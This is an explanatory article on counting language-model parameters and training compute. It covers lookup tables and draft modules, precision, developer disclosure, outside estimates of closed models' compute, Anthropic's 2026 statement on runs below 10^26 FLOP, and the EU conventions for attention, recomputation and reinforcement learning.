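Two large models from 2026 apply the same principle to short sequences of tokens, known as n-grams. DeepSeek's version, Engram, looks up the latest few tokens in a very large table and feeds the result into one of the model's layers (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). Because the lookup depends only on the text, the computer can fetch the right rows from its ordinary memory while the accelerator is still working on earlier layers. A router can't choose an expert that early because its choice depends on calculations inside the model.

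DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 196 billion Engram parameters in two modules. For each token, each module looks up the last two, three and four tokens and retrieves eight rows of 256 parameters for each length. In total, the model reads 12,288 Engram parameters per token but has to store all 196 billion.

DeepSeek gives the model's size as 552 billion "backbone" parameters in the abstract and reports the 196 billion Engram parameters later, in the description of the architecture. Leaving Engram out of the count affects one of the paper's main claims, that the base model performs comparably to DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base with a third of the total parameters. The share is 35% without Engram and 47% with it.

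DeepSeek also claims that V4.1-Flash has a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters, which is harder to reproduce. Most prompt tokens go through only half of V4.1-Flash's layers and use 8 billion parameters, while each generated token uses 16 billion. V4-Pro uses 49 billion, so the fraction is about a sixth for most prompt tokens and a third for generated tokens. Averaging 8 and 16 billion would give a quarter, but that average fits only workloads with roughly equal numbers of prompt and generated tokens.

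The Qwen Team is more open about its tables. Its abstract lists the 51 billion n-gram parameters alongside the main model's 125 billion, though shorter descriptions can easily omit the 51 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, warns readers that "125B" covers only the main model and that the n-gram table brings the total to 176 billion.

Engram tables sometimes occupy accelerator memory, especially during training, so the argument that they can be left out of the parameter count because they don't is not always valid. DeepSeek keeps its Engram tables in the accelerators' memory while the model generates answers for reinforcement learning. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) divides its Engram table among many devices during training because a full copy on each would take too much memory.

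Developers often leave draft modules out of the count too. These modules guess several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses together, which speeds up generation. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a draft module with 4 billion parameters, and Raschka notes that Tencent's Hy4-preview has one with 10 billion outside its listed 770 billion. NVIDIA (2026) listed DeepSeek V4-Flash at 284 billion parameters in May and the July version, with a draft module attached, at 304 billion. The Qwen Team still used 284 billion for the July version in its own comparison. Leaving the module out is fair when comparing answer quality, because the main model decides which guesses to keep, but less fair when comparing memory use.

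### The same count at different precisions

A parameter count becomes an amount of memory only when combined with the number of bits per parameter. Quantisation reduces memory by rounding parameters to fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3 would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits, but Kimi trained it to work with 4-bit weights, which take about 1.4 TB plus a little more for their scaling factors.

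Parameter counts don't reflect how many bits each parameter takes up. DeepSeek lists V4-Flash-Base and the finished V4-Flash with the same 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. The base model stores most of its parameters as 8-bit numbers, while the finished model stores its experts in 4 bits. Since experts make up most of the parameters, the finished model needs only a little over half as much memory.

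A "4-bit" version of a model is often more than a quarter of the size of the 16-bit original, because developers store some parts at higher precision. In *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4*, lesj0610 gives the size of the complete Qwen model at 16 bits as 360 GB, which confirms the total of 180 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. The version in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* stores the experts at 4 bits, the n-gram table at 8 bits, and the rest at 8 or 16 bits. It takes up 124 GB, about a third of the original. The n-gram table makes up 51 GB of that and stays in ordinary memory, so the accelerators hold about 73 GB.

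These figures make it possible to test a claim that a smaller model beats a larger one. The Qwen Team's model card, which Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* reproduces, compares Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model from the same company. Flash-Next scores higher on all 12 language benchmarks:

| | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6 billion | 27 billion |
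| Main model | 125 billion | 27 billion |
| With n-gram table and draft module | 180 billion | 27 billion |
| Memory at 16 bits | 360 GB | about 54 GB |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (programming tasks) | 58.7 | 42.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.7 | 89.2 |

Flash-Next wins the comparison with less than a quarter of the 27B model's active parameters, but its total parameter count is between 4.6 and 6.7 times as large. It also needs more accelerator memory. Even with its experts at 4 bits and its n-gram table moved elsewhere, it needs 73 GB, while the 27B model needs 54 GB without quantisation and would need only about 14 GB at 4 bits.

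Some claims that a smaller model beats a larger one hold under any counting convention. Flash-Next also beats Qwen3.7-Plus, which has 17 billion active parameters and 397 billion in total, on all 12 benchmarks. Even with every table and module included, Flash-Next has less than half that total. The card has only dashes in the parameter rows for Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody can check whether it is larger or smaller than Flash-Next.

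### Which question each count answers

Active parameters are the best of these counts for estimating a company's cost to process a token, and they are the usual basis for estimating training compute. A company with heavy traffic can spread the cost of storing the experts over many users, so the arithmetic for each token becomes a large part of the bill. Someone running the model for a single user bears the whole storage cost. To understand why Kimi recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, a buyer needs the model's total parameter count and precision, not its 104 billion active parameters.

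The active parameter count is an incomplete measure of how much computation a model does. Raschka cautions that it doesn't capture attention patterns, context length or routing overhead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only about a quarter more computation to generate a token after a million tokens of text than after 4,000, but the increase is much larger for DeepSeek's earlier V4-Flash. Two models with equal active counts can therefore need quite different amounts of computation on long documents.

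Effective parameter counts are meant for buyers who want to know whether a model will fit on a phone or laptop. The convention makes sense for these devices because they have far more flash storage than fast memory. But the memory a model needs depends on the software, so a measured figure in gigabytes, reported with the precision and the location of the tables, would be more useful to these buyers than a parameter count of either 2 billion or 5 billion.

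The argument for total parameters is that a model needs somewhere to store facts. DeepSeek tested three of its base models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

| Base model | Total parameters | Active parameters | SimpleQA Verified | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 30.1 | 69.5 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion Engram | 8 or 16 billion | 42.3 | 79.4 |
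| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 55.2 | 76.8 |

Factual recall rises with total size, but the middle-sized model is best at programming. V4-Pro also has by far the most active parameters, so its lead in recall could come from either its total or its active parameter count. Comparing V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash is more informative, because recall improved by 12 points with little change in active parameters. However, DeepSeek also improved the training data. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker results on pure knowledge tasks to its smaller size.

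A parameter in a lookup table may not be as useful as one in an expert. When the Qwen Team enlarged its n-gram vocabulary, loss kept falling but benchmark accuracy levelled off. This is a good reason to report the tables separately, as the Qwen Team did, so that readers can see how much the model has to store without treating the two kinds of parameter as equal.

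## Undisclosed token counts and outside estimates of compute

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but the file doesn't show how much text the developer trained it on. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, the public usually knows neither number and has to estimate both from indirect evidence.

Because C ≈ 6ND, a threefold uncertainty about training tokens is also a threefold uncertainty about compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with 300 billion active parameters on 20 to 60 trillion tokens. Its training compute would be between 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the parameter estimate could also be off by a factor of three in the same direction, the compute estimate could be off by a factor of nine.

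A model's size is a poor guide to how many tokens it was trained on, because developers no longer keep to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs of 24 scaling studies. The ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4,284 in one study that used already published models.

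### What a token count leaves out

Even when a developer publishes a token count, the amount of text it represents depends on the tokenizer. English text that comes to 15 trillion tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer would come to about 18.6 trillion with Llama 2's, and training on it would take 24% more compute. Two developers who both report 15 trillion tokens may therefore have used the same compute per parameter on different amounts of text.

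Repeating data can cause a larger discrepancy. A developer who collects 10 trillion tokens and trains on them three times could truthfully report 10 trillion tokens of data or 30 trillion tokens of training. Only the second figure gives the right compute. Neither may be suitable for predicting loss, because a model usually learns less from a page the third time than the first. Kricheli and colleagues discuss a scaling law for repeated data that replaces the raw token count with a smaller "effective" one.

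When a developer trains on synthetic data, it is unclear whose compute to count. Tokens generated by another model belong in D like any others, but 6ND leaves out the compute used to generate them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list generating synthetic data among the work that companies do before the final run. Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, asks whether the total for a small model should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data.

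Leaving post-training out of the count, as Meta did for Llama 3, used to matter little. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Developers then learned to train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of post-training can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and a pretraining token count would then account for only half of the total compute. Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year.

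Token counts don't measure the quality of the text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public dataset of each year and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. A trillion tokens from 2025 was therefore worth far more than a trillion from 2019, at least at this scale. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26, so the factor for frontier models could be quite different.

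### What developers disclose

The most systematic evidence on disclosure comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models as of May 2025. Nine questions concerned compute, including the amount, the hardware, the length of the final run and the energy used:

| Company | Gives data size | Gives compute of final run | Compute questions met (of 9) |
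|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Writer | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | 4 |
| Meta | Yes | No | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | No | No | 2 |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | 1 |
| Amazon, Google, xAI | No | No | 1 each |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | No | No | 0 |

Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI answered only the question about who provides the computing power. Despite its "No", DeepSeek gave the hardware and the length of the run, which are enough for a decent estimate of compute. The data column is less informative than it looks, because a company could answer the question by giving the size of the data used to build the model, without revealing how many times it trained on that data.

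Wan and colleagues point out that the models with the highest compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, come from the most secretive developers. Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero on basic information about the model, which includes its size.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index itself, since the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged and made several others stricter. AI21 Labs more clearly became less open, as it disclosed a training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

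Most companies publish a model card or technical report, often called a system card, with each release, but Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally leave out essential information about the model itself. The large labs were still keeping compute totals secret at the end of 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Regulators may know more than the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.

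Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the secrecy. Copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage developers from describing their training data, and developers may also see their compute as a competitive advantage. The companies that declined to take part in the index gave other reasons. One did not consider itself an AI developer, one thought this sort of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, and one said its team was too busy.

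The second excuse is weak because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. The competitive argument is stronger. A rival who knows a model's compute and benchmark scores can work out how efficiently its developer trains, and IBM and Writer have less to lose from revealing this than a company at the frontier.

### Estimating from architecture, hardware and benchmarks

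Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI models and estimates the training compute of many whose developers never published it. When it knows or can guess the architecture and the amount of training data, it counts operations, usually with 6ND. This works well for an open-weight model with a published token count. For a closed model, the parameter and token counts may both be guesses, and one guess often depends on the other.

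*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate of training compute by Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes such estimates for frontier models. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters, a figure he checked against Anthropic's likely profit margin on running them. He assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Because he derived the token count from the parameter count, the compute estimate grows with the square of the parameter count. A parameter count that is 50% too high makes the compute estimate 125% too high.

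The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × maximum speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training run achieves, and developers seldom publish it. Without it, compute estimates can differ substantially even when everything else is known, as they do for Llama 3 70B. Meta reported 6.4 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, the formula gives 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 50% more than the 6.3 × 10^24 estimated from parameters and tokens.

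The range is much wider if only the training cost is known. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $40 million, at $4 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, the run used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it means $80 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation, and Anthropic used 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, the run used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The second estimate is 13 times the first, though both rest on reasonable assumptions.

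Outsiders sometimes know only how many chips a company has. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* predicted ten times as much compute in 2026 as in 2024, with 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips in place of 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 2.9 × 10^26 operations in twelve weeks, so the newer cluster could perform about 3 × 10^27. This is the most a company could put into one run, but it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Final training runs take only a minority of research compute, according to the title of Denain and Wu's article. Estimates based on capacity therefore tend to be too high.

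When neither a model's architecture nor its training hardware is known, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from benchmark scores. It fits the relationship between compute and scores for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model's developer trains about as efficiently as the others did, which can be badly wrong. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. A curve fitted to older models would therefore give an estimate about ten times too high for a reasoning model.

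Outside estimates can also be too low. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, as pretrained on more data than any earlier model but not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. An estimate based on Grok 4's benchmark scores would understate the size of its training run.

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence grade. It expects a "confident" figure to be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of about 30, each with 90% probability. For a model listed at 10^26 FLOP with a "speculative" grade, the 90% range is about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. People who quote the database often leave out the grade.

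Comparing two models' training compute can be more reliable than estimating the total for either one. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, without knowing either total. In its illustration, which used round figures, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and new techniques would give equal performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training spending. OpenAI could have spent more on post-training for a better model, but it was short of time, data and compute for experiments.

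On these figures, OpenAI could have multiplied its spending on post-training about 90 times before GPT-5 cost as much as GPT-4.5. That leaves a lot of room for error. In a footnote, Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million and expected GPT-4.5 to be only slightly cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with the $200 million figure for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 ranks above GPT-5 on either figure, but this ranking covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thought that the whole development of GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than that of GPT-4.5.

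### Anthropic's statement of 4 December 2026

Outsiders can rarely test such estimates against a developer's own figures. A partial test became possible when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less.

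Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, made the same statement on the social network X that day. Both men co-wrote the 2020 paper that set out the 6ND estimate. McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that the models below 10^26 included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". According to IT之家, he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, not just more compute. He acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside, but thought the issue had become too important to stay silent about.

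Kaplan went further. According to another Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, but would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Two days before the statement, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which reported the views of a former White House adviser on AI, put leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP. That figure is at least ten times the level that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. The article doesn't name a model with that total or explain how it was counted.

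The two figures can both be right, because Anthropic's statement is about most of the models it released. Its 2026 releases ranged from the small Haiku 5.5 to the large Fable 5.2, and the smaller ones could make up a majority even if all the largest were above 10^26. Retellings soon replaced Anthropic's statement with a stronger claim about its frontier models. backslashN opened the LessWrong thread by writing that Anthropic's frontier models "for the most part" stay within 10^26, and a subheading in 机器之心's report makes the same change.

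Nesov corrected it in the same thread. He reads the statement as consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks the models below the line include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. If so, his guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models had been too high, and he revised it:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
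| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Implied training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 6ND | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |

One sentence from Anthropic thus led Nesov to cut a careful outside estimate by a factor of four. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of two. The smaller model accounts for the other factor of two, because model size affects both the compute per token and the number of tokens. The hardware figures fit both versions equally well, since the revised version assumes half as many chips running at half the speed to do a quarter of the work, and either run would take about twelve weeks at 40% utilisation. The agreement between the hardware and architecture methods was therefore no evidence that the earlier guess was right.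 The revised guess doesn't confirm Anthropic's statement either, because Nesov adjusted it to fit that statement.

McCandlish's complaint about overestimates applies less well to Epoch AI, which had already judged in 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so those models would have used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. Anthropic's statement covers only Claude, so it can't be used to check that forecast.

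The statement also omits most of what an outsider would need to use it. Anthropic didn't give a total for any model, list the models below 10^26 or explain how it counts compute. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified on X that the figures include post-training. This rules out the simplest way the totals could be misleadingly low, but other questions remain open.

Anthropic's statement doesn't make clear how it counts compute for a model built from an earlier one. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further training, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of Mythos 5. If Anthropic counts only the additional training for such a model, the total could be below 10^26 even though producing its parameters took more than that overall. The statement also doesn't make clear whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which Kaplan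 named as one of the main uses of compute.

Anthropic has an interest in how people receive the claim, because it supports the company's case for regulating large developers starting at 10^25 FLOP, which it has proposed since June. The claim is also good advertising, since it implies that Anthropic gets more out of each operation than its rivals do. McCandlish made the same comparison, according to IT之家, but admitted that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data.

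Anthropic also had reasons not to publish the statement, especially if it was false. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and the statement gave competitors information that Anthropic had previously withheld. A false statement would also be risky because the company's own engineers could easily contradict it. The narrow claim that more than half of the year's Claude models came in under 10^26 by Anthropic's own count is therefore probably true. The broader claim that the world's best models now need less than 10^26 has much less support.

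Outsiders could settle the matter without companies publishing every total. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host embedded evaluators, independent examiners with access similar to an employee's. They are meant to test unreleased models, but their access could also let them check how a company counts its compute and which models fall on each side of the line.

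## How the operations in a training run are counted

DeepSeek published enough about the training of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, for anyone to calculate its compute in several ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters per token, 14.8 trillion training tokens, and 2.664 million hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800 chips. Different ways of combining these numbers give totals from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold for its most demanding duties.

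### Two methods applied to DeepSeek-V3

The architecture-based method usually estimates training operations as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, this gives 222 billion operations per token, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for 14.8 trillion tokens.

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the same formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times as much. That figure is wrong because the chips never do the arithmetic for experts that a token doesn't use. Readers of official guidance could easily make this mistake. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models (2025) give the formula as 6PD and define P as the total number of parameters, but they restrict the formula to dense models, where total and active parameters are the same. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben,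 Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, states explicitly that only active parameters count.

The hardware-based method (chip-time × peak speed × utilisation) starts from DeepSeek's 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. An H800 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations at full speed. Real runs are much slower, because chips wait for data from memory and for the results of earlier calculations. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%.

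DeepSeek later reported its own figure of 385 trillion operations per second per chip, or 38.94% of the 16-bit peak (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). At that speed, the pretraining run used 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | Convention |
| The same, plus the attention the model needs | 3.7 × 10^24 | Convention |
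| The same, plus attention between all pairs of tokens | 4.1 × 10^24 | Convention |
| Chip-hours at full 16-bit speed | 9.5 × 10^24 | Ceiling for a 16-bit run |
| Chip-hours at full 8-bit speed | 1.9 × 10^25 | Ceiling for an 8-bit run |
| Chip-hours at full 8-bit speed for sparse matrices | 3.8 × 10^25 | Error |
| 6 × total parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 | Error |

The three conventions differ by only 26%, and each is defensible. The two ceilings are correct measures of how much computation the chips could have done, but quoting them as the compute of the run is an error.

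Both methods give 3.7 × 10^24 operations once the architecture-based count includes attention, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per second on each chip. At their figure of 250 billion operations per token, that is 385 trillion operations per second per chip. The published utilisation is therefore based on the architecture-based count, so the hardware formula reproduces that count. The figures do confirm that the chip-hours match the number of tokens. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which is 2.67 million hours on 2,048 chips.

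*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. This is a rough outside check on the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for the full training.

All these counts omit an additional module that DeepSeek trained with the model to predict one token further ahead. The 37 billion active parameters don't include it. The module has one layer, compared with 61 in the main model, so the chips probably did a few percent more arithmetic than the counts show.

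### Attention and long texts

For DeepSeek-V3, 6ND gives 222 billion operations per token. Adding the attention arithmetic that this formula leaves out raises the count by 13%, to 250 billion, with texts of 4,096 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues also give a second speed for the same run, 432 trillion operations per second. The two speeds differ only in which operations are counted. The higher one counts a comparison between every possible pair of tokens. The lower one leaves out half of these, because a language model reads from left to right and only needs to compare each token with earlier ones. Two widely used software packages, FlashAttention and Megatron, follow opposite conventions. Over the whole run, the choice changes the total by about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as the entire training of Gopher.

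If DeepSeek-V3 were trained on texts of 131,072 tokens, 32 times the length used in pretraining, attention would take about four times as many operations as the rest of the model combined. Developers avoid most of this computation by training on long texts only briefly. DeepSeek extended the model's context to 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens after pretraining, and the two stages together took 4% of all chip-hours. For Llama 3.1 405B, where about 5% of training used texts of 131,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed count raised the estimate from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. They recommend the simple formula for most runs, but not for training that consists mainly of texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

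The Commission's guidance on when to ignore attention appears to contain an error. According to a footnote, 6PD is safe if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. By that test, it would be safe for a model with 100,000 parameters and a context of 131,072 tokens. The test works if it uses the model's width instead of the number of parameters, as in the paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite. In a standard transformer, the ratio of the omitted attention operations to 6PD is roughly the context length divided by 12 times the width. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192, so attention adds about 8% at 8,192 tokens and 133% at 131,072. A provider that followed the footnote literally would omit more than half of the operations at the longer length.

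### Activations that the chips compute twice

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and compute them again when the backward pass reaches them. Recomputing everything means running the forward pass twice, which adds 2 operations per parameter for each token and raises the total from 6ND to 8ND, an increase of a third. DeepSeek recomputed only the normalisation steps and some of the attention matrices, and describes the overhead as minor.

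The European Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of their compute counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to the same exemption in guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They want developers to count every operation the hardware performs, including multiplications by zero, because developers could shift compute into any exempt category to avoid reporting it.

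The Commission has the better argument for excluding recomputation. Recomputation repeats calculations the chip has already done and doesn't change the finished model. If it counted, two developers could train identical models on identical text and report totals a third apart because one of them had less memory. Excluding it also gives developers little opportunity to hide capability gains, since repeating a calculation can't make a model more capable.

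The exemption is easy to apply in the architecture-based method but can be misapplied in the hardware-based one, because utilisation can be measured in two ways. The usual measure, model FLOP utilisation, covers only the arithmetic that training strictly requires. A monitor that records how busy the chips are also counts repeated work. If a run has a model FLOP utilisation of 40% and recomputes everything, the chips perform arithmetic at about 53% of their peak. A provider who puts 53% into the formula will overstate the total by a third, and a regulator who compares that figure with another provider's model FLOP utilisation of 40% will wrongly think the first run was more efficient.

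### Which peak speed to use

The H800's peak speed doubles to about 1,980 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and a chip built for 4-bit arithmetic could double that again. DeepSeek trained its model mainly with 8-bit multiplications but kept attention, the vocabulary tables and the router at higher precision.

DeepSeek trained with 8-bit numbers but measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak. A reader who knows about the 8-bit training could reasonably multiply 38.94% by the 8-bit peak and get 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the right answer. The same 385 trillion operations per second are 39% of the 16-bit peak but 19% of the 8-bit peak, so a utilisation figure can't be interpreted without knowing which peak it refers to.

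The choice of peak also determines how much an outsider can conclude from chip-hours alone. If DeepSeek had used only 16-bit arithmetic, an outsider could be sure that pretraining stayed below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since even perfect utilisation gives 9.5 × 10^24. With 8-bit arithmetic, the usual utilisation range of 20% to 60% gives 3.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, and the run would have passed the threshold at an average of 53% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek's actual utilisation was far below 53%, but an outsider couldn't work that out from its chip-hours.

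Nvidia also advertises a higher peak speed for matrices in which two of every four numbers are zero. The chip skips the zeros and finishes in about half the time, but the advertised speed includes the skipped multiplications. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't use this pattern, so the table's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations is based on a speed the chips could not have reached on this model. For models that do use it, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on the non-zero numbers.

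Whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one is a matter of convention. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This makes sense if the aim is to predict capability, because precision has little effect on what a model learns from a given number of operations. When DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, the loss with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. But under equal counting, a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits reaches a legal threshold on a smaller budget, because the same chips can perform up to twice as many operations in the same time.

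The rule is harder to apply to BitNet, an experimental design whose parameters take only 1 bit each. Multiplying by such a parameter only keeps or flips a number's sign, so the chip can replace the multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by 38.3, because BitNet's arithmetic uses 38.3 times less energy. But energy is not a count of operations, and they also say that precision shouldn't affect the count. Removing the multiplications and keeping the additions would leave about 3ND. For a run of 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula, counting additions would give 5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, while the energy ratio would give 2.7 × 10^24, which is below it. The energy figures are also for running the model, and training it may save less.

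### Generating text during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers takes only forward passes, at about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. Training on them takes the usual 6. If the developer uses every answer once, the total is 8 operations per active parameter for each token, so applying 6ND to the training tokens leaves out a quarter of the total.

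The gap widens when the developer discards answers. In a European Commission example on private synthetic data, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If the samples are equally long and the same model generates them and trains on them, then for each token of sample length, generating all 100 takes 200 operations per parameter and training on 10 takes 60. Generation therefore accounts for 77% of the compute.

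AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used an unusually large share of its training compute to choose moves, because it searched through many possible continuations before each one. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing a move took 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took 10^11, a ratio of 540 to 1. A count based only on the training examples would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

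Some methods add forward passes but very little total compute. Tülu 405B, an open model based on Llama, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and an unchanged copy of the model had to process each pair once, which also brings the count to 8 operations per parameter for each token. But the data had only about 150 million tokens, so this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute. The number of tokens affects this total much more than whether the multiplier is 6 or 8.

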